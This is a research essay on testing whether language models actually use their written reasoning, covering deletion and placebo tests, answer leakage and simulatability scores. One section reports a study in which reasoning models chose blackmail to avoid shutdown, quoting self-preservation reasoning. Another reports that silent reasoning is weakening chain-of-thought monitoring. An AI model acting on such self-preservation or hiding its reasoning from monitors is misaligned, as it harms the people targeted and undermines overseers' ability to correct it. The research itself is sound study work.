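Chat models also respond differently to text they wrote themselves. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts, then measured how uncertain each model was about every next token as it read all five models' answers. Each model was least uncertain when reading its own answers. In a comparison across sizes, this difference was close to zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and largest for those with about 70 billion.

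In another experiment, they added a single token to a fixed text. The more surprising the token was, the more uncertain the model became about what should follow. An edit could therefore make a model less certain even if it left all the necessary information in place. G. and Lindsey warn that a model whose reasoning someone else has supplied is "in an unfamiliar state", so it may not behave as it naturally would.

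This is limited evidence against deletion tests because it concerns uncertainty about the next token, not how often the final answer changed. A rationale with one sentence missing is also still mostly the model's own writing. Replacement text from a person or another model is a greater concern. It can also make a step look less important than it is, because models may ignore or overwrite it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches* that this happened often, which is one reason these researchers prefer resampling.

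### Removing the answer, or removing something else

An experimenter can estimate the effect of the edit with a *placebo deletion*, which removes an equally long stretch of text that doesn't contain the answer. Li, Hua and colleagues (2026) provide a good example to follow in *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains*, although they studied search results rather than rationales.

In the systems tested, a search finds relevant passages, one model rewrites them as a short summary, and a second model, the reader, answers the question from the summary. Rewriting can improve a reader's score by tens of points. About 80% of the summaries contained the correct answer, so the reader may only have had to find and repeat it, although developers usually attribute the improvement to better-organised evidence.

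The score is *F1*, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Precision $P$ is the share of words in the reply that belong to the correct answer, and recall $R$ is the share of words in the correct answer that appear in the reply. F1 combines them as $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. If the correct answer is "Ridley Scott" and the reader replies "director Ridley Scott", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. Researchers often multiply F1 by 100, so this reply would score 80 points.

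Li and colleagues took summaries that contained the answer and made two edited versions of each. They replaced every occurrence of the answer with [MASK] in one version, and a random span with the same number of words as the answer in the other. The table shows the change in F1 for four combinations of reader and dataset, with DeepSeek-V3 as the rewriter.

| Reader and dataset | Answer removed | Placebo | Difference |
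|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | −44.2 | −11.4 | −32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2WikiMultihopQA | −39.6 | −6.3 | −33.3 |
| GLM-4.7, HotpotQA | −48.6 | +0.7 | −49.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, HotpotQA | −44.3 | +4.2 | −48.5 |

Across all 12 combinations of reader, dataset and rewriting method, removing the answer lowered the score by 28 to 64 points more than the placebo did. In the first row, hiding a few random words lowered the small reader's score by 11 points. Without this control, an experimenter would have wrongly attributed a quarter of the loss to the missing answer. The larger readers did slightly better with random words hidden.

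The placebo does not match the first edit perfectly. If a summary gives the answer three times, the first edit inserts three masks, but the placebo, as described, inserts only one. The answer is also usually a name or a date, while the placebo masks a random stretch, which may be "was one of". Masking a different name the same number of times would be a closer match.

The placebo figures also contain an unexplained discrepancy. For the small reader on 2WikiMultihopQA with a Qwen rewriter, the main experiment implies a placebo loss of about 12.6 points, but the loss is 1.9 points in a second experiment in the same paper. Nearly all the questions were the same, so the choice of questions can't explain the gap. Using the smaller figure would raise the difference between the two edits from 32 points to about 43. The exact sizes are therefore doubtful, but both figures support the same conclusion.

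The experiment shows that readers needed the answer to be in the text, not that they ignored everything else, so its implications for the value of rewriting are less clear. Li and colleagues conclude that, without further evidence, developers can't credit most of the improvement to better-organised evidence. But these questions mostly ask for something stated in the passages, so even a careful person who had followed all the evidence would struggle to name a film's director if someone had blacked out the name everywhere. Masking the answer in the original passages as well would show whether rewriting still helped when neither text contained it. Rationales for arithmetic problems are easier to test, because a model can still calculate "370" from 408 and 38 after the number is removed.

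Li and colleagues also tried the reverse edit, adding the correct answer to summaries that lacked it. Placing "Note:" followed by the answer at the beginning of the summary raised F1 in 10 of 12 combinations, by 0.7 to 9.7 points. Inserting the bare answer between two sentences in the middle lowered F1 in nine of the 12. Adding the correct answer can hardly have removed information, so the edit itself must have caused these drops.

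### What to put in the gap

Before this study, researchers usually looked for leakage by masking the answer in the summary and comparing the reader's score with its score on the original passages. If the reader still scored higher on the masked summary, they took this as a sign that rewriting helped in some way other than giving the answer away. Li and colleagues repeated this check with Qwen2.5-7B and five placeholders. The table shows F1 relative to the original passages.

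| Text in place of the answer | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| [MASK] | +4.12 | −3.98 |
| [REMOVED] | −4.31 | −8.85 |
| "the answer was removed" | −6.36 | −6.67 |
| "thing" | −7.81 | −9.07 |
| ### | −3.33 | −6.59 |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, the apparent separate effect of rewriting depended on the placeholder. It was a gain of about four points with [MASK] and a loss of 3.33 to 7.81 points with the others, even though the questions, summaries and reader were the same each time.

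The study doesn't establish why [MASK] gave the best result. The reader may have treated it as a blank to fill in from memory. It could also have copied "thing" as its answer, which would score zero. Checking the replies would help test both explanations.

Subtracting the placebo helps because both edits insert the same placeholder. Let $A$ be the effect of losing the answer and $E$ the effect of having [MASK] in the text. Removing the answer changes the score by $A + E$ and the placebo changes it by $E$, so the difference is $A$. In the first row of the earlier table, $E$ is −11.4 and $A$ is −32.8. Comparing with the original passages leaves $E$ in the result, because those passages contain no [MASK].

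The cancellation is exact only if [MASK] has the same effect in both places, which is doubtful. A mask over a director's name may prompt the model to guess, while a mask over "was one of the" probably won't. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of this effect could remain. With the answer covered, results on 2WikiMultihopQA varied by almost 12 points across their five placeholders, which roughly indicates how large the remaining error could be. An error of that size is too small to overturn a difference of 28 to 64 points, but it could easily overturn a five-point difference. The placebo can also remove useful information, in which case $E$ includes the effect of that loss and the subtraction understates the effect of losing the answer.

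### An inserted sentence that made answers negative

Placeholder text had a more extreme effect in the studies of answer lines. In an early version of the experiment that removed lines such as "The answer is 370," Garcia replaced them with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." Phi-3-mini then put the wrong sign on 58 of 100 answers, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model did so on 94 of 100. In the pencil problem, this would mean answering −370.

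With this sentence in place, Qwen's accuracy was only 6%, but Garcia found that in most cases the model gave the right number with a minus sign in front. The low accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model couldn't find the answer without the answer line. Damaging the end of the solution, including the inserted sentence, raised accuracy to 16%, which suggests that the damaged text had been causing errors.

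Garcia then switched to "The calculation above gives the result." With this sentence, Qwen's accuracy was 27%, well below the 61% it scored with an answer line. Phi-3-mini's accuracy instead rose from 34% with a correct answer line to 41% with the "verify" sentence and 90% with the new one. Removing a correct answer cannot have given Phi-3-mini more information, so the improvement must have come from the wording or from how the scoring program parsed the replies.

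To limit this effect for Qwen, Garcia looked separately at the 76 of 300 problems that Qwen solved both with the answer line and with the neutral sentence. This excludes the answers that the neutral sentence spoiled, but the remaining problems may be unusually easy or robust. Reading a sample of replies before scoring any is a simpler precaution, and would easily reveal a pattern like 94 minus signs in 100 answers.

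### Clues that survive the mask

An edit can also fail by removing too little. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini choose moves in chess endgames and explain them. Other models then tried to identify the move from the position and the explanation. With the explanation intact, Llama-3.3-70B identified the move 68.0% of the time. After a "strict" mask hid the chess notation for moves, it did so 7.3% of the time, compared with 4.7% from the position alone.

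Part of this drop comes from replies with no readable move, which counted as failures and were more common with masked explanations. Most of the drop remains among readable replies, where the rate fell from 78% to 17% because the written moves had been giving the answer away.

Strict masking still left clues in 56.7% of the 60 explanations that Parfenova checked with an automatic search. An explanation might still mention promotion (a pawn reaching the far end of the board) or moving the king in front of the pawn. In an endgame with few pieces, such a description may fit only one or two legal moves. A "maximal" mask removed everything the search could detect, but Parfenova cautions that a description of the strategy can narrow down the move without naming a piece or a square.

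These clues seem to have helped Llama little, since it found the move equally often under the strict and maximal masks. GPT-4.1-mini did much better with strictly masked explanations, recovering its own moves 38% to 39% of the time on the full set of 200 puzzles, against 7% to 8% for Llama. It may have used the remaining clues better, and it may also have chosen the same move again without their help. The study doesn't report how often it did so from the position alone.

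Leftover clues also occur with short factual answers. Li and colleagues searched 829 masked summaries from 2WikiMultihopQA for fragments of the answer and found possible ones in 96 (11.6%). For example, "Scott" could remain after they masked "Ridley Scott", and a reader who replied "Scott" would still score 67 points. Some of the 96 were false alarms, such as "heart" when the answer was "Heart attack", but the search also could not recognise paraphrases.

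The chess study also suggests that irrelevant text may not be a neutral replacement. Parfenova had Qwen2.5-32B rank every legal move in 50 puzzles. In the group of puzzles with brief explanations, the correct move was in the model's top three 42% of the time when it saw only the position, but 26% of the time when it also saw a brief explanation of a different puzzle. Some tests of rationales use similar text, including the unrelated reasoning that Liu and colleagues substitute and the irrelevant facts in *LIFT*. Their scores may therefore reflect distraction as well as the loss of the original text.

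### What a clean deletion has to control

In the pencil problem, deleting "The answer is 370" also shortens the rationale by four words. The placebo deletion should remove the same number of words, but every sentence in the original rationale matters to the calculation. The experimenter could therefore add "The shop sells pencils" to the full rationale, then delete either that sentence or the answer line. Because small models give extra weight to whatever comes last, the added sentence should sometimes follow the answer line.

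*StrictPRMBench* (2026), a test of models that grade reasoning, pairs deletions of necessary steps with deletions of unnecessary ones, matched by length, position and difficulty. The two deletions in a pair usually come from different questions, and the paper warns that matching cannot remove all differences in meaning or difficulty. Deleting a necessary sentence and an unnecessary one from the same rationale, in separate runs, avoids comparing across questions.

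Deleting a whole sentence and renumbering the steps avoids the need for a placeholder. When only a single number has to be hidden, testing several placeholders, each with its own placebo, is better than testing one. If the sign of the result depends on which placeholder the experimenter uses, the test hasn't measured the effect of the missing number.

The words that force an answer are also an addition, so they need their own control. *ROM* (2026), a method for stopping models that reason for too long, cuts the reasoning and adds a cue to answer. Its experiments also test adding the cue to the complete reasoning. This had only a small effect, so the cue alone could not explain the improvement from cutting.

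Deleting only "370" from step 2 leaves "408 minus 38 is", which a language model will tend to complete, so the edit itself would prompt the model to do the subtraction. The remaining text should consist of complete sentences that don't refer to anything deleted. For example, "Subtracting 38 from this" makes no sense after the sentence containing 408 has gone.

Searching for "370" would miss paraphrases such as "three hundred and seventy" and "thirty short of four hundred". A person or another model can look for these, but a more useful check is to give a reader the edited rationale without the question and see how often the reader can still name the answer. For the pencil problem, the edit would also have to remove the steps before the answer, or the reader could do the subtraction.

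A rationale can hint at the answer without stating it. For example, "The total is a little under 400" would help a model choose between 370 and 470. In a multiple-choice question, a sentence that rules out two of four options raises the chance of a correct guess from 25% to 50%. Removing every such hint may also remove real reasoning, as Parfenova notes of the maximal mask. A study could report a light deletion and a thorough one side by side, each with a placebo of the same length.

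## Does an unchanged answer show that the deleted step was unused?

The controls for a clean deletion help to explain why an answer changed, but an unchanged answer is harder to interpret. Suppose an experimenter deletes step 1 of the pencil problem, "17 times 24 is 408", and the model still answers 370. The model may not have used the step, but there are also at least four ways an answer can stay the same after the deletion of a step that mattered.

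The answer may stay the same because a later step repeats the deleted step's result. Step 2 is "408 minus 38 is 370", so deleting step 1 removes the multiplication but leaves its product, 408. The model may have depended on step 1 to write step 2, but once step 2 is in the text, step 1 adds little. For the imaginary model in the scoring examples, deleting step 1 lowers the probability of 370 only from 0.98 to 0.97.

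There may be another way to reach the same answer. A longer rationale might include a check: "One full box and 14 pencils went back. 16 times 24 is 384, and 384 minus 14 is 370." The check does not contain 408, so it would still give the answer if the experimenter deleted steps 1 and 2 entirely.

If the test lets the model continue after the deletion, the model may write "17 times 24 is 408" again. It may instead redo the multiplication in the internal calculations that produce the next token, without writing it out.

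The design of the test determines which of these can happen. Forcing an immediate answer stops the model from rewriting the step, and deleting everything after the step removes later copies of it. Neither stops the model from doing the calculation without writing it out, as long as 17, 24 and 38 are still in the question.

### Removing steps that back each other up

Steps 2 and 3 of the pencil rationale both state the answer. The invented probabilities from the scoring examples illustrate the effect of deleting each step alone and of deleting both.

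| Steps removed | Probability of 370 | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | |
| Step 2 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| Step 3 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Steps 2 and 3 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The separate drops add up to 0.08, but the joint drop is six times that. While either step remains, the model can read 370 from it. Someone who ran only the separate deletions would conclude that neither step mattered much.

Joint deletion is harder for step 1. Deleting every sentence that contains 408 removes steps 1 and 2, but step 3 still states an answer derived from 408, and the probability falls only to 0.90. Deleting step 3 as well leaves only the question. In a short rationale, deleting every trace of an early step can therefore mean deleting the whole rationale. The experimenter can still measure the step's contribution by adding it alone to the question, which raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.49. Deleting it from the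 full rationale lowers the probability by only 0.01.

The *Shapley value*, from game theory, combines such comparisons by averaging how much a step contributes when the steps are added one at a time in every possible order. For the pencil problem, the values are 0.14 for step 1, 0.39 for step 2 and 0.35 for step 3, which add up to the 0.88 that the whole rationale contributes. Leo Gao applied the method to chains of thought in 2023. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gao found steps can overdetermine an answer, meaning that more than one of them is enough to produce it. Shapley values account for redundancy but not for leakage, since step 3 gets 0.35 without adding any calculation.

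Testing groups of steps is difficult because it can take so many runs. A rationale with $n$ steps has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and $2^n - 1$ groups of any size. Six steps give 15 pairs and 63 groups, which is manageable. The responses in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, and a response of that length has 10,296 pairs and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ groups. At 100 continuations per test, the pairs alone would take more than a million runs for one response.

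Experimenters therefore have to choose which groups of steps to delete together. Searching the text for a number and deleting every sentence that contains it takes little work, but it misses copies that are worded differently. Truncation also deletes steps together and needs only one run per step, but it can't remove an early step and its copies while keeping the unrelated material that follows.

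### Spoiling the earlier steps

The True-Thinking Score, or TTS, from Zhao and colleagues deals with backups by spoiling them. For each step $s$, let $C$ be the steps before it and $y^*$ the answer the model gives after its full rationale. Let $s'$ and $C'$ be versions with slightly altered numbers. The score combines two differences in probability:

- necessity $= P(y^* \mid C, s) - P(y^* \mid C, s')$
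- sufficiency $= P(y^* \mid C', s) - P(y^* \mid C', s')$
- $\text{TTS}(s) = \frac{1}{2}(|\text{necessity}| + |\text{sufficiency}|)$

The prompt always includes the question. The experimenters add the words "The final result is" immediately after step $s$ and measure each probability there, so the model can't use copies in later steps. They use absolute values because a mistaken step that leads the model away from its final answer also has an effect.

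The check in the longer pencil rationale shows why both differences are useful. Suppose that with steps 1 and 2 intact, altering the check lowers the probability of 370 from 0.98 to 0.94. The necessity is only 0.04 because step 2 already states the answer. Now suppose that steps 1 and 2 contain wrong numbers, and the probability is 0.80 with the correct check and 0.10 with an altered one. The sufficiency is 0.70 and the TTS is 0.37. An ordinary test that leaves the earlier steps intact would measure only the 0.04 difference.

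Zhao and colleagues count a step as decorative if its TTS is 0.005 or less. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps met this definition, as did about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of those from Nemotron3-Super-120B, which had the highest average score. Scores were very uneven. When a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved harder competition problems, the mean was about 0.03 and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

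These shares probably overestimate how much reasoning went unused. Altering the earlier steps leaves the question intact, so a model that can redo a calculation from the question will do about as well with the altered step as with the true one, and both differences will be near zero. Most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, as one would expect if the models were redoing them silently. A step can also guide later reasoning without changing the answer the model would give if it had to answer immediately, as Bogdan and colleagues argued about forced answers in general.

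High scores can also mislead. Later steps scored higher on average, but they are also more likely to state the answer. In the pencil example, the correct check ends in 370, so copying that number could explain the sufficiency of 0.70.

The pruning experiment is better evidence that many steps were dispensable, because it removed them together. Zhao and colleagues ranked the steps in Nemotron3-Super-120B's solutions by TTS, deleted the lowest-scoring half and gave the model the rest. The model kept most of its accuracy, whereas deleting the highest-scoring steps reduced accuracy quickly. If each low-scoring step had been dispensable only because other low-scoring steps could replace it, deleting them together should have reduced accuracy more. But the remaining half would often have included the answer, so the experiment mainly shows that the model could do without the deleted steps when it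 read a finished solution.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the writing stage by training Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its own pruned solutions and giving it new MATH problems. Its accuracy stayed at 88%, while the average length of its reasoning fell by a third, from 732 tokens to 488. The paper gives the cut as 66%, which seems to be the share that remained. On GSM8K, the reasoning became a fifth shorter and accuracy rose from 76% to 87%.

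The trained model could reach its answers while writing much less. But training changed the model that wrote the original solutions, and may have taught it to do without steps it used to need. The same problem arose with retrained image classifiers.

### When the deleted content comes back

During resampling, the model can restore what the experimenter deleted. Bogdan and colleagues discarded continuations that began by restating the deleted sentence, but the same content could still reappear several sentences later.

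Macar and colleagues therefore resample again whenever a sentence similar in meaning to the deleted one reappears. The content's *resilience* is the number of times they must resample before it stays absent. They then calculate *counterfactual++ importance*, which compares the final answers from continuations that include the original sentence with those from continuations in which no similar sentence appears from that point on. As in the earlier resampling test, they measure the difference using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers.

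They applied this to a scenario in which a model may blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair, apparently to avoid being shut down. Four reasoning models each produced 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail. Sentences expressing self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations," disappeared after about one to four interventions and had a counterfactual++ importance of only 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that set out a plan had larger effects once their content was permanently removed.

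By the ordinary resampling score, every kind of sentence had been about equally important. Removing a plan seems to have had little effect at first because the model often made the same plan again. The models rarely restored the self-preservation sentences and still chose blackmail, so the unchanged outcome is much stronger evidence that those sentences did little.

Applying the method to arithmetic would require a better test of similarity. Macar and colleagues compare sentences using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that roughly represent meaning. "17 times 24 is 408" and "17 times 24 is 418" would probably look almost identical, although they lead to different answers. "480 minus 72 is 408" might look like a new idea, although it restores the missing product. Searching for the value itself would be safer.

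Counterfactual++ importance also selects unusual continuations. Suppose that after step 1 is deleted, the model still writes the product, 408, in 96 of 100 continuations and answers 370 in all 96. In the other four it never writes 408, and two of those end in a wrong answer. The deletion changes only 2% of answers overall, but half the answers are wrong when the product is absent. The second figure is closer to what the experimenter wants to know, but it comes from only four runs, in which the model may have gone wrong for some other reason.

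The source of a replacement sentence also affects the result. In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to hold back. Some were *on-policy*, meaning the model had produced them as continuations of that text. Others were written by hand, by another model, or by the same model in a different context.

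The sentences from elsewhere barely changed the final decision. The on-policy sentences had larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing. In the blackmail scenario, the on-policy sentences had no visible effect on the surrounding text 11.4% of the time, compared with 24.5% to 27.6% for the other three kinds.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because an on-policy expression of doubt may also be more specific to the plan it interrupts. The comparison concerns decisions about how to act, and a wrong number in a calculation may have a different effect. The method takes even more compute than ordinary resampling, because every repeated intervention needs further continuations.

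### When the edit changes the route

Deletion and corruption tests both assume that the edit doesn't change the rest of the model's process. Kang and colleagues, in a master's project at Brown University, tested this assumption by having OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model, add two three-digit numbers.

The model's reasoning followed a regular pattern. For 111 + 435, it would write 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. The experimenters prepared 256 such chains, changed a digit in one input to a step, and recorded the next number the model produced. If they changed 511 to 611, the model could follow the altered number and write 641, or ignore it and write 541. On average, it followed the altered number 39.3% of the time.

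In the last step, the model only had to copy the final sum from the previous line. When the experimenters altered that sum, the model still gave the original one about half the time. Kang and colleagues infer that in those cases the model had already determined its answer independently of the chain. That is possible, but the model could also have recovered the original sum by redoing the addition, because the line still contained "541 + 5".

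Their later experiments suggest that at least some answers may instead have stayed the same because the model detected the edit and stopped relying on the altered text. They tested this by controlling *attention*, the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. They recorded attention patterns from 20 other problems without edits, then imposed those patterns on runs that contained an edit.

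| Attention during the edited run | How often the model followed the altered number |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Fixed to patterns from unedited problems | 73.3% |
| Fixed to patterns from edited problems | 14.7% |

The control in the last row shows that fixing the attention did not by itself make the model follow the altered number, so it matters that the patterns came from ordinary, unedited runs. When those patterns made the model read the text as it normally would, it followed the altered number in most cases. So the unchanged answers in the first row seem to reflect the model's response to the edit more than its usual way of adding.

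Earlier research on language models' internals found a similar effect on a smaller scale. When experimenters disabled one component, others that had contributed little compensated for the loss. Kang and colleagues argue that a small error was enough to cause such a switch in their experiment, and that the switch changed whether the written steps described the model's process.

The figures come from a single model doing easy sums, and from the second addition in each chain, where the effect was among the strongest. Forcing attention patterns onto a model is also artificial, and a model forced to attend to a number may use it more than it otherwise would. The experiment altered numbers rather than deleting steps. A deletion leaves no false number for the model to reject, so the effect could be smaller, although a missing step might also make the model compute the answer differently.

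Kang and colleagues also let the model continue freely after an edit and examined 60 of the continuations. In 73.3% the model pointed out the error and corrected it, and in only 3.3% did it carry the error through to a wrong answer. In the rest, it reached the right answer by adding a step that explained the error away, or by abandoning its own working at the end. Final answers alone would suggest that the model barely depended on the steps. But a model that corrects an error has read the step, and its correction may be part of how it reaches the answer.

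### What the model can do without the step

If a model can solve a problem from the question alone, an unchanged answer reveals little about whether it used the deleted step. An average over many problems can also hide the effect of deletion on the problems that the model can't solve this way. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 problems without a rationale, and deleting a step changes its answer to four problems. The overall rate of change is 4%, but if all four are among the ten problems that the model can't solve without a rationale, the rate for those ten is 40%. Claude Opus's low necessity on GSM8K may be this kind of average, because the problems are easy for it.

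Experimenters can avoid this by reporting results separately for problems the model fails without a rationale. They should ask each question several times, because a model can guess right once, especially with only four options. They also need to prevent hidden reasoning during the question-only run, because it would give the model a rationale.

Even low question-only accuracy doesn't rule out silent calculation. A model that can't solve a whole problem without writing out the steps may easily redo one missing step when it has the rest of the solution. Kang and colleagues make a similar point about harder tasks, where each step is still much easier than the whole.

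In Jia and Mu's study of task difficulty, for example, Gemma-2-9B nearly always answered GSM8K problems correctly even after they corrupted a step. They class most of these cases as *silent bypass*, in which the model carries on correctly without mentioning the error. But in Garcia's experiments, models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered at most 5% of GSM8K problems correctly without a written solution. Gemma is only slightly larger, so it probably couldn't have solved most of these problems without written reasoning either. It could still repair one wrong step and write out the rest, so its low error rate doesn't mean that the written reasoning was unnecessary.

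Jia and Mu say that their method prevents the model from working out the answer again from the question, because the model has to continue the corrupted text instead of answering in a new turn. This claim seems too strong, because the question is still in the context, and a model that ignores a false step could use it to work out the right value.

Their other category of unchanged answers is *self-correction*, in which the model's output explicitly identifies the error. The table gives the results for Gemma. Another language model assigned the categories.

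| Dataset | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The distinction matters because a model that corrects a step has evidently read it, whereas one that bypasses it may not have used it. But the two are hard to distinguish reliably. When Jia and Mu changed the judging model's instructions, the share of unchanged answers that it classed as silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two human readers agreed with each other on nearly all of a sample of 500, but their labels matched the judging model's original labels only 76% of the time. In most of the disagreements, the readers labeled as a bypass what the judging model had labeled as a correction.

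The share of wrong answers did not depend on those instructions, so the link between difficulty and error is more reliable. The link also appeared across the 29 MMLU subjects tested, which all used the same four-option format. The share of wrong answers ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. A second model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the same general pattern. A DeepSeek model trained for reasoning followed errors less often, so its steps would look less important in a test that recorded only final answers.

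However, "difficulty" here is measured by the model's ordinary accuracy with its reasoning written out, which doesn't show whether the model needs that reasoning to answer. Questions about global facts are hard if the model doesn't know the facts, and written calculation won't supply them. A model that is unsure of a fact may accept a confident false statement, so a high error rate on such questions is better evidence of uncertainty than of computation in the text. Measuring question-only accuracy on the same problems would help to distinguish uncertainty from computation.

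### As models calculate more silently

A test that works on one generation of models may reveal little about the next. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

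One of these properties is the need to write reasoning down. The institute gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write any working. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the tests, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while models tested earlier could only solve problems that would take up to about six minutes. These times estimate how hard the problems are for people, not how long the model took.

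The trend is likely to continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better silent reasoning to some changes in model architecture and to lower *perplexity* after initial training, which means that the model predicts text more accurately. Developers try to lower perplexity because it generally makes models more capable, so silent reasoning tends to improve along with other abilities, even if nobody trains for it directly.

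As models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, unchanged answers in deletion tests will become more common and less informative. Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that removing the rationale changed most of their model's answers on algebra word problems, which the model could rarely solve without one. A model that can solve 40-minute competition problems silently could probably answer most of those questions without a rationale. Deleting its rationale would then change few answers, whether or not the model had used it.

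A model that can compute a step without writing it down may still use the written step when it is available, and compute it internally only when an experimenter deletes it. Similarly, a person who can multiply 17 by 24 mentally may still write down 408 and work from the written number because it is easier or more reliable. If a newer model's answers survive more deletions than an older model's, the newer model may rely less on its written reasoning, or it may just be better at replacing the deleted steps.

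To tell whether a model did not use a deleted step or silently replaced it, experimenters can compare models on problems that are equally far beyond what each can solve without written steps. Xin's box puzzle is suitable because experimenters can add swaps until a model fails without written steps. They would have to find that limit again for every new model, and a problem beyond it could still contain individual steps that the model can replace when they are deleted.

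An experimenter can also block the silent route. In the pencil problem, after the model writes step 1, the experimenter could change "17 boxes of 24 pencils" in the question to "some boxes of pencils", so that the product 408 is available only from the rationale. If the model answers 370 with step 1 present and can't answer without it, it must be able to use the written product. But this result wouldn't show that the model relied on step 1 when the question was complete.

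Some rationales contain information that the model can't recalculate, even without any editing. During a long task, a model may record an arbitrary choice, or a plan that its actions and their results don't reveal. It can't work out by silent calculation which of two equally good options it chose earlier. If deleting that record leaves the model's later behaviour unchanged, and no copy survives elsewhere, silent recalculation is not a plausible explanation. The model may have made the same choice again by chance or habit. The experimenter can check this by measuring how often the model makes that choice without the record.

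## Does a rationale help another reader beyond giving away the answer?

Besides deleting text, researchers can look for leakage by giving the rationale to a different model and measuring how much better that model does. If the rationale contains useful working, it should help even when it doesn't state the answer.

The starting point for such measures is *simulatability*, which is how well an observer can predict a model's output. The observer, called the reader here, can be a person or another model. A simple score for a set of rationales is the reader's accuracy with them minus its accuracy without them:

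$\text{gain} = \text{Acc}(\hat{y} \mid x, \hat{e}) - \text{Acc}(\hat{y} \mid x)$

Here $x$ is the question, $\hat{e}$ is the rationale and $\hat{y}$ is the writer's answer. The reader has to predict $\hat{y}$ even if it is wrong. If the writer answered 360 to the pencil problem, a prediction of 360 counts as correct.

Suppose a reader correctly predicts the answers to 10% of such problems from the question alone. If each rationale simply stated the answer, as in "The answer is 370", the reader's accuracy would rise to 100%. That 90-point gain is the largest any rationale could achieve, even though the text contains no reasoning.

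Rationales written by people often give away the answer too. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) showed people crowdsourced rationales for everyday multiple-choice questions, along with the answer options but not the questions. People picked the right answer for 43% of rationales from the CoS-E collection and 78% of those from ECQA, a more carefully written collection.

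A rationale that leaks the answer can also be informative. For a question about which Spanish-speaking North American country you can get a great cup of coffee in, the rationale "Mexico is one of the largest coffee production country" gives away the answer but also supplies a relevant fact. Sun and colleagues sorted 1,221 CoS-E rationales and found that only 141 added background knowledge, and 82 of those also leaked the answer. Discarding every leaking rationale would therefore have removed more than half of the informative ones. A good measure has to separate the effect of the leaked answer from the effect of the added knowledge within the same rationale.

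### Averaging leaking and non-leaking cases

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a score called LAS in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. Their reader was T5, a language model trained to predict the writer's answers from the question, the rationale or both. They class a rationale as leaking if the reader can predict the answer from the rationale alone.

Each rationale scores 1 if it turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 if it makes no difference. LAS averages these scores separately for leaking and non-leaking rationales, then takes the mean of the two averages:

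$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}(\text{LAS}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{LAS}_{\text{non-leaking}})$

In an invented set of 100 rationales, 90 leak the answer. Of those, 60 correct the reader's prediction and 30 make no difference, so the average gain is 60/90, or 0.67. Of the other ten, three help, one misleads and six make no difference, so the average gain is (3 − 1)/10, or 0.20. LAS is the mean of 0.67 and 0.20, about 0.43. The unadjusted gain is 62/100, or 0.62.

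The adjustment gives the ten non-leaking rationales as much weight as the other 90, so the score is sensitive to a few cases. Hase and colleagues estimated that about 85% of human explanations leaked the answer in an earlier version of CoS-E, and about 97% did in e-SNLI, the collection by Camburu and colleagues. At a 97% leakage rate, the remaining 3% of explanations determine half the score.

The reader, T5, can also misclassify rationales. Three of the researchers did the reader's task on a sample of 600 cases. They could identify the answer from the explanation alone in 87 of the 214 cases that T5 had classed as non-leaking.

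A more basic weakness of LAS is that it still gives credit to rationales that leak the answer. "The answer is 370" scores 1 whenever the reader couldn't have predicted the answer from the question alone, and LAS limits only the leaking group's total contribution. If every rationale leaks, LAS is undefined because there are no non-leaking cases to average.

### Comparing a rationale with a restatement

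Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) objected in *REV* that accuracy can show whether a rationale supports an answer but not whether it adds anything new. They found that LAS gave high scores to sentences that only combined an ECQA question with its answer. Rationale Quality (RQ), which measures the reader's gain in accuracy at finding the correct answer and does not adjust for leakage, also gave these sentences high scores.

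REV uses such a sentence as its baseline. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?", the baseline is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." Chen and colleagues train one reader to recover the answer from the baseline $b$, and another to recover it from the baseline and the rationale $r$ together. The score for an answer $y$ is:

$\text{REV} = \log p(y \mid r, b) - \log p(y \mid b)$

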